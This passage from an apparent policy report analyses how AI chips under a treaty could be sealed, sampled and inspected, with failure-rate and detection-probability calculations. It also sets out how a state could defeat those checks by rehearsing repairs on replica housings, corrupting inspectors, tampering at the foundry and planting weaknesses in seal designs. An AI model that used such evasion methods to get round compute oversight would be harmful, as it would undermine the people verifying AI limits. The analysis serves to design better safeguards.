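| Signed challenge | No | Yes, unless someone copied the key | Fails | Available on Nvidia's H100 |
| Timing fingerprint | No | Yes, in small tests | Fails | Prototype |
| Power-off log | No, only when someone had a good chance to open it | No | May be unreadable | Proposal |
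| "All OK" signals | No, but a missing signal is a reason to look | No | Stop | Proposal |
| Cameras | Show who handled the server | No | Still work | Available, but not to treaty standard |
| Laboratory imaging | Yes, including changes inside | Compares the chip with its design | Still works | Proposal |

If a chip's signing key comes from its housing, a signed challenge can show whether the housing has been opened. Cutting the wall of a PUF enclosure changes the key, and Petrie and Aarne note that an adversary can't sign the chip's reports without the right key. The inspector then checks whether the signature is valid. But an attacker who read the key before cutting the wall could keep signing with a copy. To catch that, the inspector has to measure the housing directly and compare the result with the first measurement, which is kept in a register. The register should hold different measurements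 from the ones that produce the key, or anyone who steals the register can forge the chips' signatures.

Even an untampered housing won't give exactly the same reading twice. Bellemare sets out the usual requirements for a PUF. Repeating a measurement must give the same answer up to a small error, and altering the object must, with high probability, change the answer to at least one challenge. Because only one answer has to change, an inspector who tries only a few of many possible challenges may miss the alteration. As with a wire mesh, allowing for drift with temperature can also let a small cut go undetected. The inspector can reduce this problem by letting the chip cool before measuring it, or by having factory readings at several temperatures.

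Tee and Happel's method fingerprints a chip by making its parts compete to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the parts get there. Tee and Happel ran the test 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, at about 2.9 seconds a run. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. With so few chips, the true rate for paired runs could be as low as 98.5%, in which case 15 genuine chips per 1,000 would fail. Tee and Happel haven't established whether the fingerprint stays stable through transport, power cycles and changes in temperature, all of which a chip goes through before its first inspection. Even a perfectly reliable fingerprint wouldn't show whether someone had opened the housing.

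Aarne and Petrie proposed the log of power-off periods. Many physical attacks are easier on a chip that is switched off, so the host would have to explain each period. Suppose the log shows that the chip was off for three hours on 9 March. A repair record for a failed fan and camera footage of someone replacing it would probably be enough of an explanation. If the footage for those hours is missing, the inspector has a reason to send the chip to a laboratory. The log proves nothing by itself, and someone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to rewrite it.

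Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any chip that fails to send one. As with Johnston's anti-evidence seals, the warning sign is that something is missing. The inspector could learn of a possible break-in within minutes, which would remove much of the delay that makes tamper evidence weaker than tamper response. However, a loose cable would also stop the signal, and someone who had copied the chip's key could keep sending it after a break-in.

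Every proposal uses cameras to watch people. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists tamper-proof cameras among its means of verifying how states use their chips. Scher and Thiergart would point cameras at the chips to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to have its own cryptographic identity and to be in view of at least one other camera. They say the purpose-built cameras the IAEA uses aren't commercially available, and they couldn't confirm that the best ordinary model they found stamps its footage with time and place. A technician working on a board may block even a good camera's view of it.

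Laboratory imaging is the only method in the table that shows the inside of the silicon, so it could reveal an attack that left the housing intact. Ansari lists cutting chips open to examine a cross-section among the ways to detect a state's tampering, but this destroys the chip. Bellemare points to hardware designer Andrew Huang's work on checking chips with infrared light, which might avoid destroying them. Both methods require the correct design to compare the chip with.

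Baker's proposal is least detailed here, because it leaves open how inspectors would recognise tampering. It does list secure and affordable methods of inspecting chips among the preparations a treaty would need. Chip inspectors can borrow their procedure from nuclear inspectors, but the seal still has to be developed.

### Heat, failures and repairs

An AI chip's housing is harder to keep sealed than a cask of spent fuel, which can stay closed for years because nobody has a reason to open it. The chip runs hot, and its temperature rises and falls as jobs start and stop, which strains glue and solder and shifts electrical readings. When something breaks, the operator wants a technician in the server within hours.

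Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough failure rate, though the data are from 2024. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions on its 16,384 chips over 54 days, Meta attributed 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory, which is in the same package, for a total of 220. If each of these had meant one broken chip, a site with 100,000 chips would report

220 × (365 / 54) × (100,000 / 16,384) ≈ 9,100 broken chips a year,

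or about 25 a day.

This is probably too high, because a restart or reset can clear some faults without anyone replacing the chip. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, in which staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, the same site would replace only 450 chips a year, or a little over one a day. But 0.45% of 1,056 is about five chips, a small basis for a rate, and those chips may have been under less strain than Meta's.

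The two estimates differ by a factor of twenty, and a host could exploit that gap to cheat. Suppose it wants to divert 1,000 working chips in a year by reporting them as broken. If inspectors know that about 450 failures a year is normal, the reported total more than triples and they will ask why. If 9,100 is normal, the total rises by 11%, which a bad production batch or a cooling fault might also cause.

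A host that wanted to cheat could falsely report chips as broken, then keep using some at an undeclared site and let its engineers practise getting through the housing on others. Real repairs also give the host an excuse for a damaged seal or a gap in the power log. If technicians open servers all day, camera footage of one more doing so won't look suspicious.

Sealing only the chip and its board can remove many of the excuses for breaking the seal. Technicians can replace fans, cables and power supplies without touching it. When a board fails, they replace the whole board with its seal intact instead of repairing it on site. This would waste some boards that a technician could have fixed, but it gives inspectors a simple rule, because the host never has a legitimate reason to break a seal.

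If a seal encloses a whole rack, the alternative to replacing dead chips is to include spares and leave the dead ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. Either way, the rack would eventually run out of spares.

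Inspectors can't attend every replacement unless they live at the site. The host could instead put each failed board in a locked cage, under a camera, until the next visit. With monthly visits, the cage would hold about 760 boards at the higher failure rate and about 40 at the lower one. Inspectors could then take a few to a laboratory and test whether they are broken. If a chip reported as failed started normally there, the host would find it hard to explain, especially if this happened more than once.

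Unlike spent fuel, AI chips can be replaced. If inspectors have doubts about a chip, they can insist on its destruction, and the host loses perhaps $30,000. A treaty could make destruction automatic for small numbers of damaged seals, so that inspectors wouldn't have to accuse a state of cheating whenever a technician broke one by accident. However, destroying a chip doesn't address whatever it may already have computed.

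### Destroying the chip

The last step is disposal, since every chip eventually breaks or becomes obsolete. A host could report that it had melted a chip that is still running elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Baker would have inspectors watch a fixed destruction procedure, with unattended cameras as a backup. The chip's register entry then closes with the date, the place and the names of the witnesses.

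The witness therefore has to know that the right chip is going into the furnace. A broken chip can't sign a challenge, and Tee and Happel's fingerprint also needs a working chip, so a broken chip can be identified only by its housing. This is a strong argument for giving every chip a pattern that an inspector can check without power. The inspector should also open the housing before the chip is destroyed, in case the host has put a worthless board inside a genuine housing.

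Baker also suggests the cheaper option of requiring the host to store old chips until they are no longer useful. This may work while new generations of chips arrive every year or two. But a treaty that slowed AI development could keep old chips useful for longer, and inspectors would have to keep checking the seals in the warehouse.

### What inspectors may not see

The host will want to keep some information from the inspectors. An AI company's most valuable secrets are its code and its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures these secrets would be among the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Where inspectors need to see code, Scher and Thiergart suggest using staff who live on site and have limited contact with their own country.

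Checking a seal requires much less access. The operator can stop the job and switch off the server before the inspector comes near it, and the chip's main memory loses its contents without power. The inspector then sees only a metal housing and a label. To get a signature, the operator restarts the chip with nothing confidential loaded. This interrupts paying work, so the host will want to limit how often it happens, but it doesn't expose a model.

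Some secrets are harder to protect. Anyone who walks through the building can learn roughly how many chips it has and how they are connected and cooled. Power-off logs show how busy a company's machines are, which its competitors would like to know. Aarne and Petrie say camera feeds must not reveal anything about the computations, so the cameras would have to avoid screens and perhaps even status lights. Laboratory imaging could expose the chip designer's secrets as well as the host's. Nvidia, for example, would not want a foreign laboratory to have detailed images of its latest chip and the design files to compare them with.

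The host may also suspect that the inspectors' instruments are there to spy, or that an inspector will leave something behind. Baker acknowledges that any physical proximity to sensitive information carries some risk, but points out that states accepted this risk in nuclear treaties. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a precedent for private companies, American meat producers, which can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. But those inspectors work for the producers' own government, and a foreign inspector in a military data centre is much harder to accept.

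*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed a compromise for the related problem of checking that AI doesn't control certain functions of a weapon, such as the decision to fire. The weapon's owner would open the parts that matter to the treaty (verification zones) and keep the rest closed (quarantine zones). Inspectors would assume that the closed parts contained AI until the owner proved otherwise. In a data centre, the open zone could include the housings, the labels and a connector for signed challenges, while the network equipment and the operators' screens stayed closed.

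If the host wanted to close an entire hall to inspectors, Mittelsteadt's rule would have them assume the worst about the chips inside. Scher and Thiergart's method of compute accounting requires the host to demonstrate that the chip-hours it can't account for are too few for a forbidden training run. If it keeps 2,000 of its 100,000 chips in a closed hall, they count as unverified for every hour of the year, or about 17.5 million chip-hours. A host could keep a small military hall secret as long as the hall's chip-hours fit within the limit on unverified computing.

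## How many chips to inspect, and how often

Inspectors can't check every chip at a site with 100,000 chips, so they check a random sample. The right sample size depends mostly on how many chips the host would have to tamper with to gain anything important. For a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip, inspectors need to check about 300 chips if the host has tampered with 1,000, but 95,000 if it has tampered with only one.

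### The sampling formula

Suppose a site has ten chips, two of them with broken housings, and inspectors pick three chips at random. They miss the first broken one if it is among the seven they don't inspect, which has a probability of 7/10. If they miss it, the probability that they also miss the second is 6/9, because six of the nine remaining chips go uninspected. They therefore miss both with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or about 47%, and find at least one about 53% of the time.

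If a site has N chips, the host has tampered with d of them and inspectors check n, the same reasoning gives

chance of a miss = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1),

with one factor for each tampered chip. This is the exact, or hypergeometric, form. It equals C(N − d, n) / C(N, n), the share of all possible samples that contain no tampered chip. If d is small compared with N, every factor is close to the first, so

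chance of a miss ≈ (1 − n/N)^d.

The approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss (49% instead of 47% for the ten chips), so it errs on the side of caution. If b is the chance of a miss that inspectors will accept, they should check

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

chips, rounded up.

The IAEA (1982) gives this formula in its technical manual on safeguards statistics. In one example, a store holds 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. A state that wanted 1,500 kilograms would have to empty 75 items, and inspectors would have to check 470 items to keep the chance of missing all of them to 5%. Krieger and Burr compared the formula with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* and found that it requires at most three more inspections than necessary in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

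The same formula confirms that Aarne and Petrie's factory sample of one device in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. A footnote in their report gives the correct formula for the 63%, 1 − (1 − p)^n, but mislabels it as the chance that examiners sample none of the altered devices. To have a 95% chance of catching such a batch, examiners would have to test about three devices in 1,000. At the original rate, they would catch a batch of only 100 altered devices less than 10% of the time.

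### How many chips a violation needs

The table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 chips. The last column assumes two inspector hours per chip.

| Tampered chips | Inspections for a 10% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | Inspector hours for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 70 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 106 | 691 | 2,952 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 1,049 | 6,697 | 25,887 | 51,800 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 95,000 | 190,000 |

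Inspectors don't know d, so they have to plan for the smallest violation they care about. The IAEA plans around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group gave the agency provisional values in 1977 for this quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. An AI treaty would need to set values for the same four goals, and its equivalent of the significant quantity would depend on what it forbids.

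For a ban on large training runs, Shavit calculates d from the amount of computing. A run of H operations needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish in T days, where a is the number of operations each chip does per day. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would need about 10 H100 chips for a year, and a run about 30 times larger would need 314. To have a 90% chance of catching the run among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to make about 24,300 inspections a year for the smaller run and 771 for the larger one. These figures allow for the chance that an inspected chip has no record of the run, because chips in Shavit's design log their activity only at random moments. If a host used 16,384 tampered chips, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, inspectors would need to check only 17 chips.

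The host can't gain much by using fewer chips for a longer run. With half as many chips, the run takes twice as long, so inspectors get twice as many chances to find one of them. Shavit finds that even a run 100 times longer lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

Splitting the violation between sites doesn't help the host either, if inspectors plan for it. Say the host has two sites of 50,000 chips each, and inspectors check 150 at each, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip if that site alone has 1,000. If the host instead puts 500 at each site, inspectors have a 22% chance of finding none at a given site, but only a 5% chance (22% × 22%) of finding none at either. The IAEA manual proves this in general for stores of nuclear material. Several companies could also contribute chips to the same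 forbidden run, so Shavit suggests treating all the chips in a country, or even the world, as a single stock.

Aarne and Petrie point out that a host may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model from a protected system. To have a 95% chance of finding that device, inspectors would have to check 95,000 of the 100,000 chips, and by then the host could have copied the model anywhere. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a limit on large training runs, but it is a very poor way to keep a model from leaking, so the chip itself has to prevent leaks.

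All these figures are based on inspectors picking chips individually from the whole site. Opening a few racks and checking all 72 chips in each would be quicker, but the host may have put its 1,000 tampered chips together in 14 of the site's 1,389 racks. Checking four whole racks, or 288 chips, would then find a tampered chip only about 4% of the time.

Sealing each rack instead of each chip can make small violations easier to find. If the host tampers with ten chips in one rack, it breaks one of 1,389 seals. Inspectors can then have a 95% chance of finding the violation by checking 1,320 seals instead of 25,887 chips. This works only if technicians don't have to keep opening the racks.

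### How many inspectors this takes

The assumption of two hours per chip comes from Shavit's rough estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, which is about two hours each in a 2,000-hour working year. Shavit thought this rate especially likely if the host brought the chips to a central location. Nobody has timed such an inspection, and a laboratory examination would take much longer.

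At this rate, one inspector could check 300 chips in about 15 weeks. A 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip every month would require about four full-time inspectors if 1,000 chips had been tampered with, 35 if 100 had been, and 311 if 10 had been. Those 311 inspectors would cover a single site, while the IAEA has a core group of about 275 for the whole world.

Monitoring only large runs would take far fewer inspectors. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover a world stock of 10 million chips and have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes a similar calculation for a stock of 2.5 billion chips. If a serious violation needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of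 catching it. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 58 to 580 inspectors.

The host also loses computing time. Baker, who wrote the nuclear comparison, assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Examining 300 chips a year would then use up 30,000 chip-days, less than a thousandth of the yearly capacity of a site with 100,000 chips. A host could hardly call that an unreasonable burden, though it might object to the visits for other reasons.

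Once the IAEA is confident that a state has no secret nuclear facilities, it lowers its detection targets and inspects the declared ones less often, because the state would have nowhere to process diverted material in secret. This way of saving work may not transfer to chips, because a host can run a forbidden job on tampered chips without moving them out of the declared data centre.

### Tampering that inspectors overlook

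An inspector may pick a tampered chip and see nothing wrong with it. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, treat selecting a defective item and identifying it as separate events and combine their probabilities. For chips, if an inspector recognises tampering with probability q, and d is small compared with N,

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − q × d/N)^n.

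With 1,000 tampered chips among 100,000, a sample of 300 contains three of them on average. If the inspector recognises every tampered chip in the sample, the probability of finding at least one is 95%. If the inspector recognises only one in ten, the probability falls to about 26%, and inspecting about 3,000 chips would bring it back to 95%.

More inspections can't always make up for inspectors often failing to recognise tampered chips, and in such cases a better instrument would help more than extra inspectors. If the host has tampered with only ten of 100,000 chips, and the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of recognising each tampered chip, checking every chip once has only a 65% chance of detecting the tampering.

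The host can also choose a kind of tampering that is hard to recognise. Bevill and colleagues describe how a state could take a lot of nuclear material from a few items or a little from many. The IAEA calculates the detection probability across this range and reports the lowest. Similarly, a chip owner could hide the same amount of computing by making 1,000 usage meters read zero or by making all 100,000 read 1% too low. In the second case, every chip the inspectors pick has been tampered with, but a 1% error may look like ordinary variation. If their test recognised the tampering once in 10,000 tries, 300 inspections would have only a 3% chance of finding it.

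### Why a class break is different

The formula for overlooked tampering assumes that each tampered chip gives the inspector an independent chance to detect the tampering. With a class break, an inspector who can't see the damage on the first chip won't see it on the next thousand either.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host has a method inspectors can't detect. Then

detection probability = 0.8 × (1 − chance of a miss by ordinary sampling).

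If there is a 20% chance that inspectors cannot recognise any of the tampered chips, inspecting 300 chips from a stock of 100,000, of which 1,000 are tampered, gives a 76% chance of detecting the tampering. Inspecting all 100,000 raises this only to 80%. If inspectors instead missed each tampered chip independently with a probability of 20%, 300 inspections would give a 91% chance of detection and 373 would give 95%. Inspectors fail to recognise 20% of tampered chips on average in both cases, but more inspections can raise the chance of detection above 80% only when the failures are independent.

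To raise the 80% limit, inspectors need a different kind of check. Adding a second check that the host has an independent 20% chance of defeating raises the limit to 96%. Inspectors could also send a few of the sampled chips to a laboratory, where an examiner may notice a repair that looks perfect on site. For a fixed budget, 200 ordinary inspections and ten thorough ones may well be better than 300 ordinary ones.

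### When to visit

A broken housing stays broken unless the host repairs or replaces it, so inspectors can spread their sample over the year. If they check 25 chips a month and the host has tampered with 1,000, they have a 22% chance of finding at least one in the first month, 78% within six months and 95% within twelve. This takes no more work than one large inspection, but a forbidden training run could easily finish before they find anything.

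Timing matters even more if the host can remove the evidence afterwards, for example by destroying the tampered chips and reporting them as failures. Inspectors then have to arrive while the violation is going on. If they visit at random moments, an average of λ times a year, the chance that no visit falls within a violation lasting t years is

e^(−λt).

If inspectors visit at random times, averaging 12 visits a year, the chance that no visit falls during a 60-day violation is e^(−1.97), or about 14%. Cutting that chance to about 5% would take 18 visits a year. At 12 visits a year, about one gap in twenty between visits would also be longer than three months.

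Visits on fixed dates avoid the long gaps that random visits can leave, but the host knows when inspectors will come. If they come on the first of every month, a 60-day violation will span at least one visit, but the host can stop and clean up before each one. The host could also start on the second of the month, finish within 29 days and avoid inspection every time. Random visits at the same average rate would have a 61% chance of falling at least once within those 29 days.

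A compromise is to visit once in every calendar month, on a random day. The gap between visits is then at most about two months. However, after a visit on the 3rd, the host knows that no inspector will come until the next month. A fixed yearly number of visits creates a similar problem, because if inspectors have used them all by October, nobody will come in November or December. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses contests of this kind, in which an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a period. In its solution, the inspector's best strategy depends only on how many inspections and how much time remain. An inspector who wants to stay unpredictable therefore has to save some visits for late in the year.

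A visit also has to include a tampered chip in its sample. If each visit during the violation finds one with probability p, the chance of escape becomes e^(−λpt). For 1,000 tampered chips and a 60-day violation, the results are:

| Visits a year | Chips per visit | Chips a year | Chance that the violation escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 86% |
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 65% |
| 12 | 300 | 3,600 | 15% |

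Twelve small visits are better than one large visit that inspects the same total number of chips, although they need more travel. Neither plan is good at catching a short violation in progress.

Surprise also depends on how much notice the host gets. Under the IAEA's basic agreements, inspectors gave 24 hours' notice. States that accept the stronger Additional Protocol agree to two hours' notice for the same inspections, or less in exceptional circumstances. For chips, the notice should be shorter than the time the host needs to hide the evidence. Two hours may be too short to replace 1,000 tampered housings but long enough to move a few trolleys of servers.

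### Missing chips and false alarms

When inspectors ask to see 300 chips, the host may be unable to produce some that are under repair or in transit. If inspectors picked replacements, a cheating host would claim that every tampered chip on the list was under repair, and the inspection would find no tampering.

Counting the missing chips doesn't solve this. If 1% of chips are normally unavailable, an honest host will on average fail to produce three out of 300. A host that also hides 1,000 tampered chips will fail to produce about six. If inspectors raised an alarm when six or more chips were missing, they would catch the cheating host only 55% of the time and wrongly suspect the honest one 8% of the time.

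Inspections work better if the host lists all its unavailable chips before inspectors announce their sample. The host must then produce any chip that isn't on the list, and failing to do so counts as a violation. A cheating host could list its tampered chips as unavailable, but inspectors can check the list's length and take a separate sample from it, starting with the failed boards in storage. Shavit compares an outright refusal to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt.

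False alarms are harder to avoid. If one in 1,000 housings looks tampered with only because heat or a careless technician damaged it, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one false alarm. At 300 inspections a month, an honest host would face about 3.6 false alarms a year. If each one led to an accusation, the treaty would probably not last long.

Inspectors could require two suspicious chips before accusing a host. In a sample of 300, this lowers the chance of accusing an honest host to about 4%. It also lowers the chance of catching a host that tampered with 1,000 chips from about 96% (including cases where accidental marks raise suspicion) to 84%. Checking about 430 chips would bring the chance of catching that host back up to 95%, but would raise the chance of a false accusation to 7%.

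A better remedy is for inspectors to respond to the first mark by sending that chip to a laboratory and checking more chips nearby. This takes some of an honest host's time but doesn't accuse it of anything. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system in advance to learn its typical false alarms, and agree on increasingly detailed investigations that end by attributing the problem to error or malice. Cankaya also points out that a host has less to fear from inspections if it can plausibly dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance that inspectors find tampering and can show that it was deliberate.

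### How much detection deters cheating

Aumann and Lindell explicitly allow for a covert adversary that will risk detection if the gain is large enough. Under the deterrence condition, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain.

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been tampered with, inspecting 70 chips is enough, rather than 300, when the penalty is worth twice the gain from tampering. If the penalty is worth ten times the gain, inspecting 11 is enough.

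The condition assumes that a host keeps its gain after being caught, as it would if the forbidden model were already trained. If inspectors catch it in time to take the gain away, the condition becomes

detection probability × penalty > (1 − detection probability) × gain.

If the penalty is worth twice the gain from cheating, a detection probability above one third is enough to deter a violator who is caught early enough to lose the gain, compared with one half for a violator who keeps it. Earlier detection is therefore worth paying for even if the probability of detection stays the same.

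*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of two countries that agree to restrain their AI development. In its example, a country that secretly breaks the agreement must go undetected for 12 months to succeed. Cheating becomes no better than cooperating when verification would expose it at an average rate of 0.0319 times a month, which gives a 32% chance of detection over the 12 months. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take almost eight times the detection rate. If the country needed only three months, deterring it with the same payoffs would take four times the original rate. The amount of verification also has an upper limit, because neither country will accept a burden greater than its gains from cooperation.

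A government that only wants to make cheating not worth the risk can accept a much smaller sample than one that expects a single successful violation to be disastrous. The first might accept 70 inspections, but the second would want at least 300, and preferably some tamper resistance as well.

The calculation also depends on the host's beliefs, which may differ from the inspectors'. In the class-break example, inspectors who don't know whether the host has an undetectable method estimate a 76% chance of catching it. The host knows whether it has one. If it doesn't, it faces a 95% chance of being caught, and even a modest penalty should deter it. If it has a method it trusts completely, it sees almost no chance of being caught, so no penalty will deter it, and more inspections would affect only a host that is already deterred.

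## What a state can do to defeat seals and inspections

A state can spend years developing a way to open seals before first using it. It can practise on copies and have its own examiners look for mistakes. Smugglers rarely have that opportunity, although they have fooled inspectors with much less preparation.

### A smuggling network and a state

The Super Micro case shows how much a private network can do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within about three weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors say that insiders at the manufacturer helped falsify the paperwork, and that the network set out thousands of dummy servers for the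 manufacturer's auditors. It allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, after loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. A surveillance camera recorded the work. One of the three men charged, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

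Nobody in the alleged scheme needed to open a chip, but Ansari sorts attackers who do into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules mostly attack the chip's logic, for example through weak firmware checks. Well-funded private groups in permissive countries can also carry out selective physical attacks, such as working out a key from small changes in the chip's power use. States have laboratories that can cut open, probe and rewire chips. The tiers have become less distinct because the physical attacks on server memory in 2025 and 2026 needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

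The table compares a smuggling network with a state that has signed a treaty and means to cheat.

| | Smuggling network | State under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Can be billions of dollars, mostly spent on chips | Far more than any of these attacks would cost |
| Laboratories | Rented or second-hand equipment | Its own chip-analysis laboratories |
| Staff | Brokers and a few insiders | Hundreds of specialists |
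| Time alone with the chip | As long as the chip is useful | Until the next visit |
| Control of the site | Complete, until the police find it | Owns it, but has to let inspectors in |
| Copies to practise on | Any chips it can afford to ruin | Spare chips, and housings it may have helped to design |

A smuggler attacking a self-protecting chip already has privacy and time. A state also has laboratories, specialists and enough money to ruin hundreds of chips while looking for an attack. If it finds one that is cheap to repeat, the state can pass it on to smugglers.

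A state attacking a sealed and inspected chip has less time than a smuggler and has to put everything back as it was. Laboratories help it repair the housing, but its authority over the site probably matters more, because it can give orders to people whom a smuggler would have to bribe or deceive.

A large staff is also a risk for the state, because somebody may talk. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats its regulator to rely on a few trusted employees, though they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They think a state could use hundreds of people. If each of 300 people had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 26% in the first year and 78% over five years.

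The Soviet Union kept a much bigger secret for longer. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a hidden weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. At a rate of one in 1,000, dozens of them would have talked every year, but the first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, did so only in 1989. The convention has no inspection system, so it is a poor example of impromptu inspections making cheating harder, though Petrie and Aarne cite it as one. American and British teams first visited the Soviet sites in 1991, after Pasechnik had told the British about the programme.

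### Practising on copies

A state can develop a class break in secret by building a replica of the whole arrangement, including the housings, cameras and reference photographs, and testing attacks on it until one works. Cankaya expects a state to use only the methods that prove reliable in such rehearsals.

The host's repairs have to be very reliable to escape detection. Suppose the host opens and repairs 1,000 of 100,000 housings, and 5% of the repairs have a flaw that an inspector would recognise. Inspectors who check 300 chips a month have a 14% chance of finding a flawed repair in the first month and an 83% chance within a year. If only one repair in 1,000 is flawed, the chance within a year is less than 4%.

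The host also has to know how reliable its repair method is. It must complete about 60 repairs in a row without a flaw to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of its repairs are flawed, and about 3,000 to be equally sure that fewer than one in 1,000 are.

The inspecting side can make cheating harder by keeping count of the housings. If it manufactures them, it can supply few spares, require the host to return every damaged one, and change the materials periodically so the host has to start practising again. It can also keep some of its laboratory tests secret if it runs them after the chip has left the host's site.

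A determined state will respond by practising on imitation housings. Small differences in glue or glass between the imitations and the real housings could ruin its results, since it can tolerate only one bad repair in 1,000. But if the imitations are good enough, and the state's examiners are as skilled as the treaty's, it can be confident of escaping detection however many chips inspectors check.

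### Corrupting the inspectors

A host that controls an inspector can repair signs of tampering less carefully, because the inspector can overlook a mark or tell the host in advance which chips are on the inspection list. Someone at headquarters could do more damage by changing the reference photographs for many sites.

In 2005 Johnston and colleagues warned that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its inspectors or on the staff who processed and interpreted their data. They didn't accept that escorting inspectors around a site made up for this. They admitted that background checks guarantee nothing, and thought the best protection was probably to treat employees well, since disgruntled staff are more likely to turn to theft, espionage or sabotage.

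Sending inspectors in pairs helps a lot if the pairs are random. If 14 of 275 inspectors worked for the host, the chance that a single inspector was one of them would be about 1 in 20, and the chance that both members of a random pair were would be about 1 in 400. Cankaya also suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other, but to reassure a host that fears spies among the inspectors.

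Inspectors can protect the sample list by drawing it up only when they arrive, using random numbers that both sides contribute. Each side and a third party can keep separate copies of the reference records, so that an altered copy won't match the others. The date of a surprise visit is harder to protect, because several people have to know it to arrange travel. If one of them informs the host, it could hide its altered chips before the inspectors arrive.

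### Tampering before there is a seal

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than laboratory work on finished chips. An attacker who alters the design, the packaging or the process at the foundry (the factory that makes the silicon) can put the same hidden function in every chip in the production run, at almost no extra cost per chip. This tampering happens before the seal is fitted, so the seal stays intact.

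Examiners who take apart a sample of finished devices can detect an altered batch because its devices differ from the rest. If the state alters the whole run, every device looks the same, and examiners have to compare the chip with its approved design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a way to check a scanned chip against its design among the problems that still need research. Even a perfect comparison of layouts could miss some alterations. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers changed only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This added no components and left the layout unchanged, which makes it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

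How easily a state could tamper with chips during manufacture depends on who makes them. Ansari notes that in 2023 TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only makers of the most advanced processors. A state that buys from them would have to plant people inside a foreign company or corrupt one of its suppliers. A state with its own factories, as China increasingly has, could order them to make the changes. Inspectors could be stationed in those factories, but the manufacturing process has hundreds of steps, and the host's engineers understand it much better than the inspectors do.

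As a partial defence, Petrie and Aarne suggest building the monitoring circuit into the same piece of silicon as the AI processor, so that a manufacturer can't easily divert some of the processors before the monitor is added. But such a chip is harder for outsiders to audit, and the foundry can still alter both parts together. A more thorough defence is to assume that the chip may report false information and check its work from outside.

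A state that helps design the seal can also plant a weakness in it. Petrie and Aarne's examples are an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack, and an unwanted electrical connection between components that somebody who knows about it can exploit. They think such weaknesses may be very hard to guard against with confidence. The state that planted one would already have a class break when inspectors began fitting the seals.

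The other side could bar the host from designing the housings for its own chips, but the host would then worry about hidden functions in foreign hardware. A design simple enough for both sides to check would suit both better, which favors a passive housing with a random pattern over an electronic one. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

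The two sides could also each design a housing and put one inside the other, so that a weakness planted by one side would open only the housing it designed. The second housing would make the chip harder to cool. Public contests to break the design would also help find weaknesses, though a state that had planted one would have a strong reason to stop its own experts from revealing it.

### Swapping chips between visits

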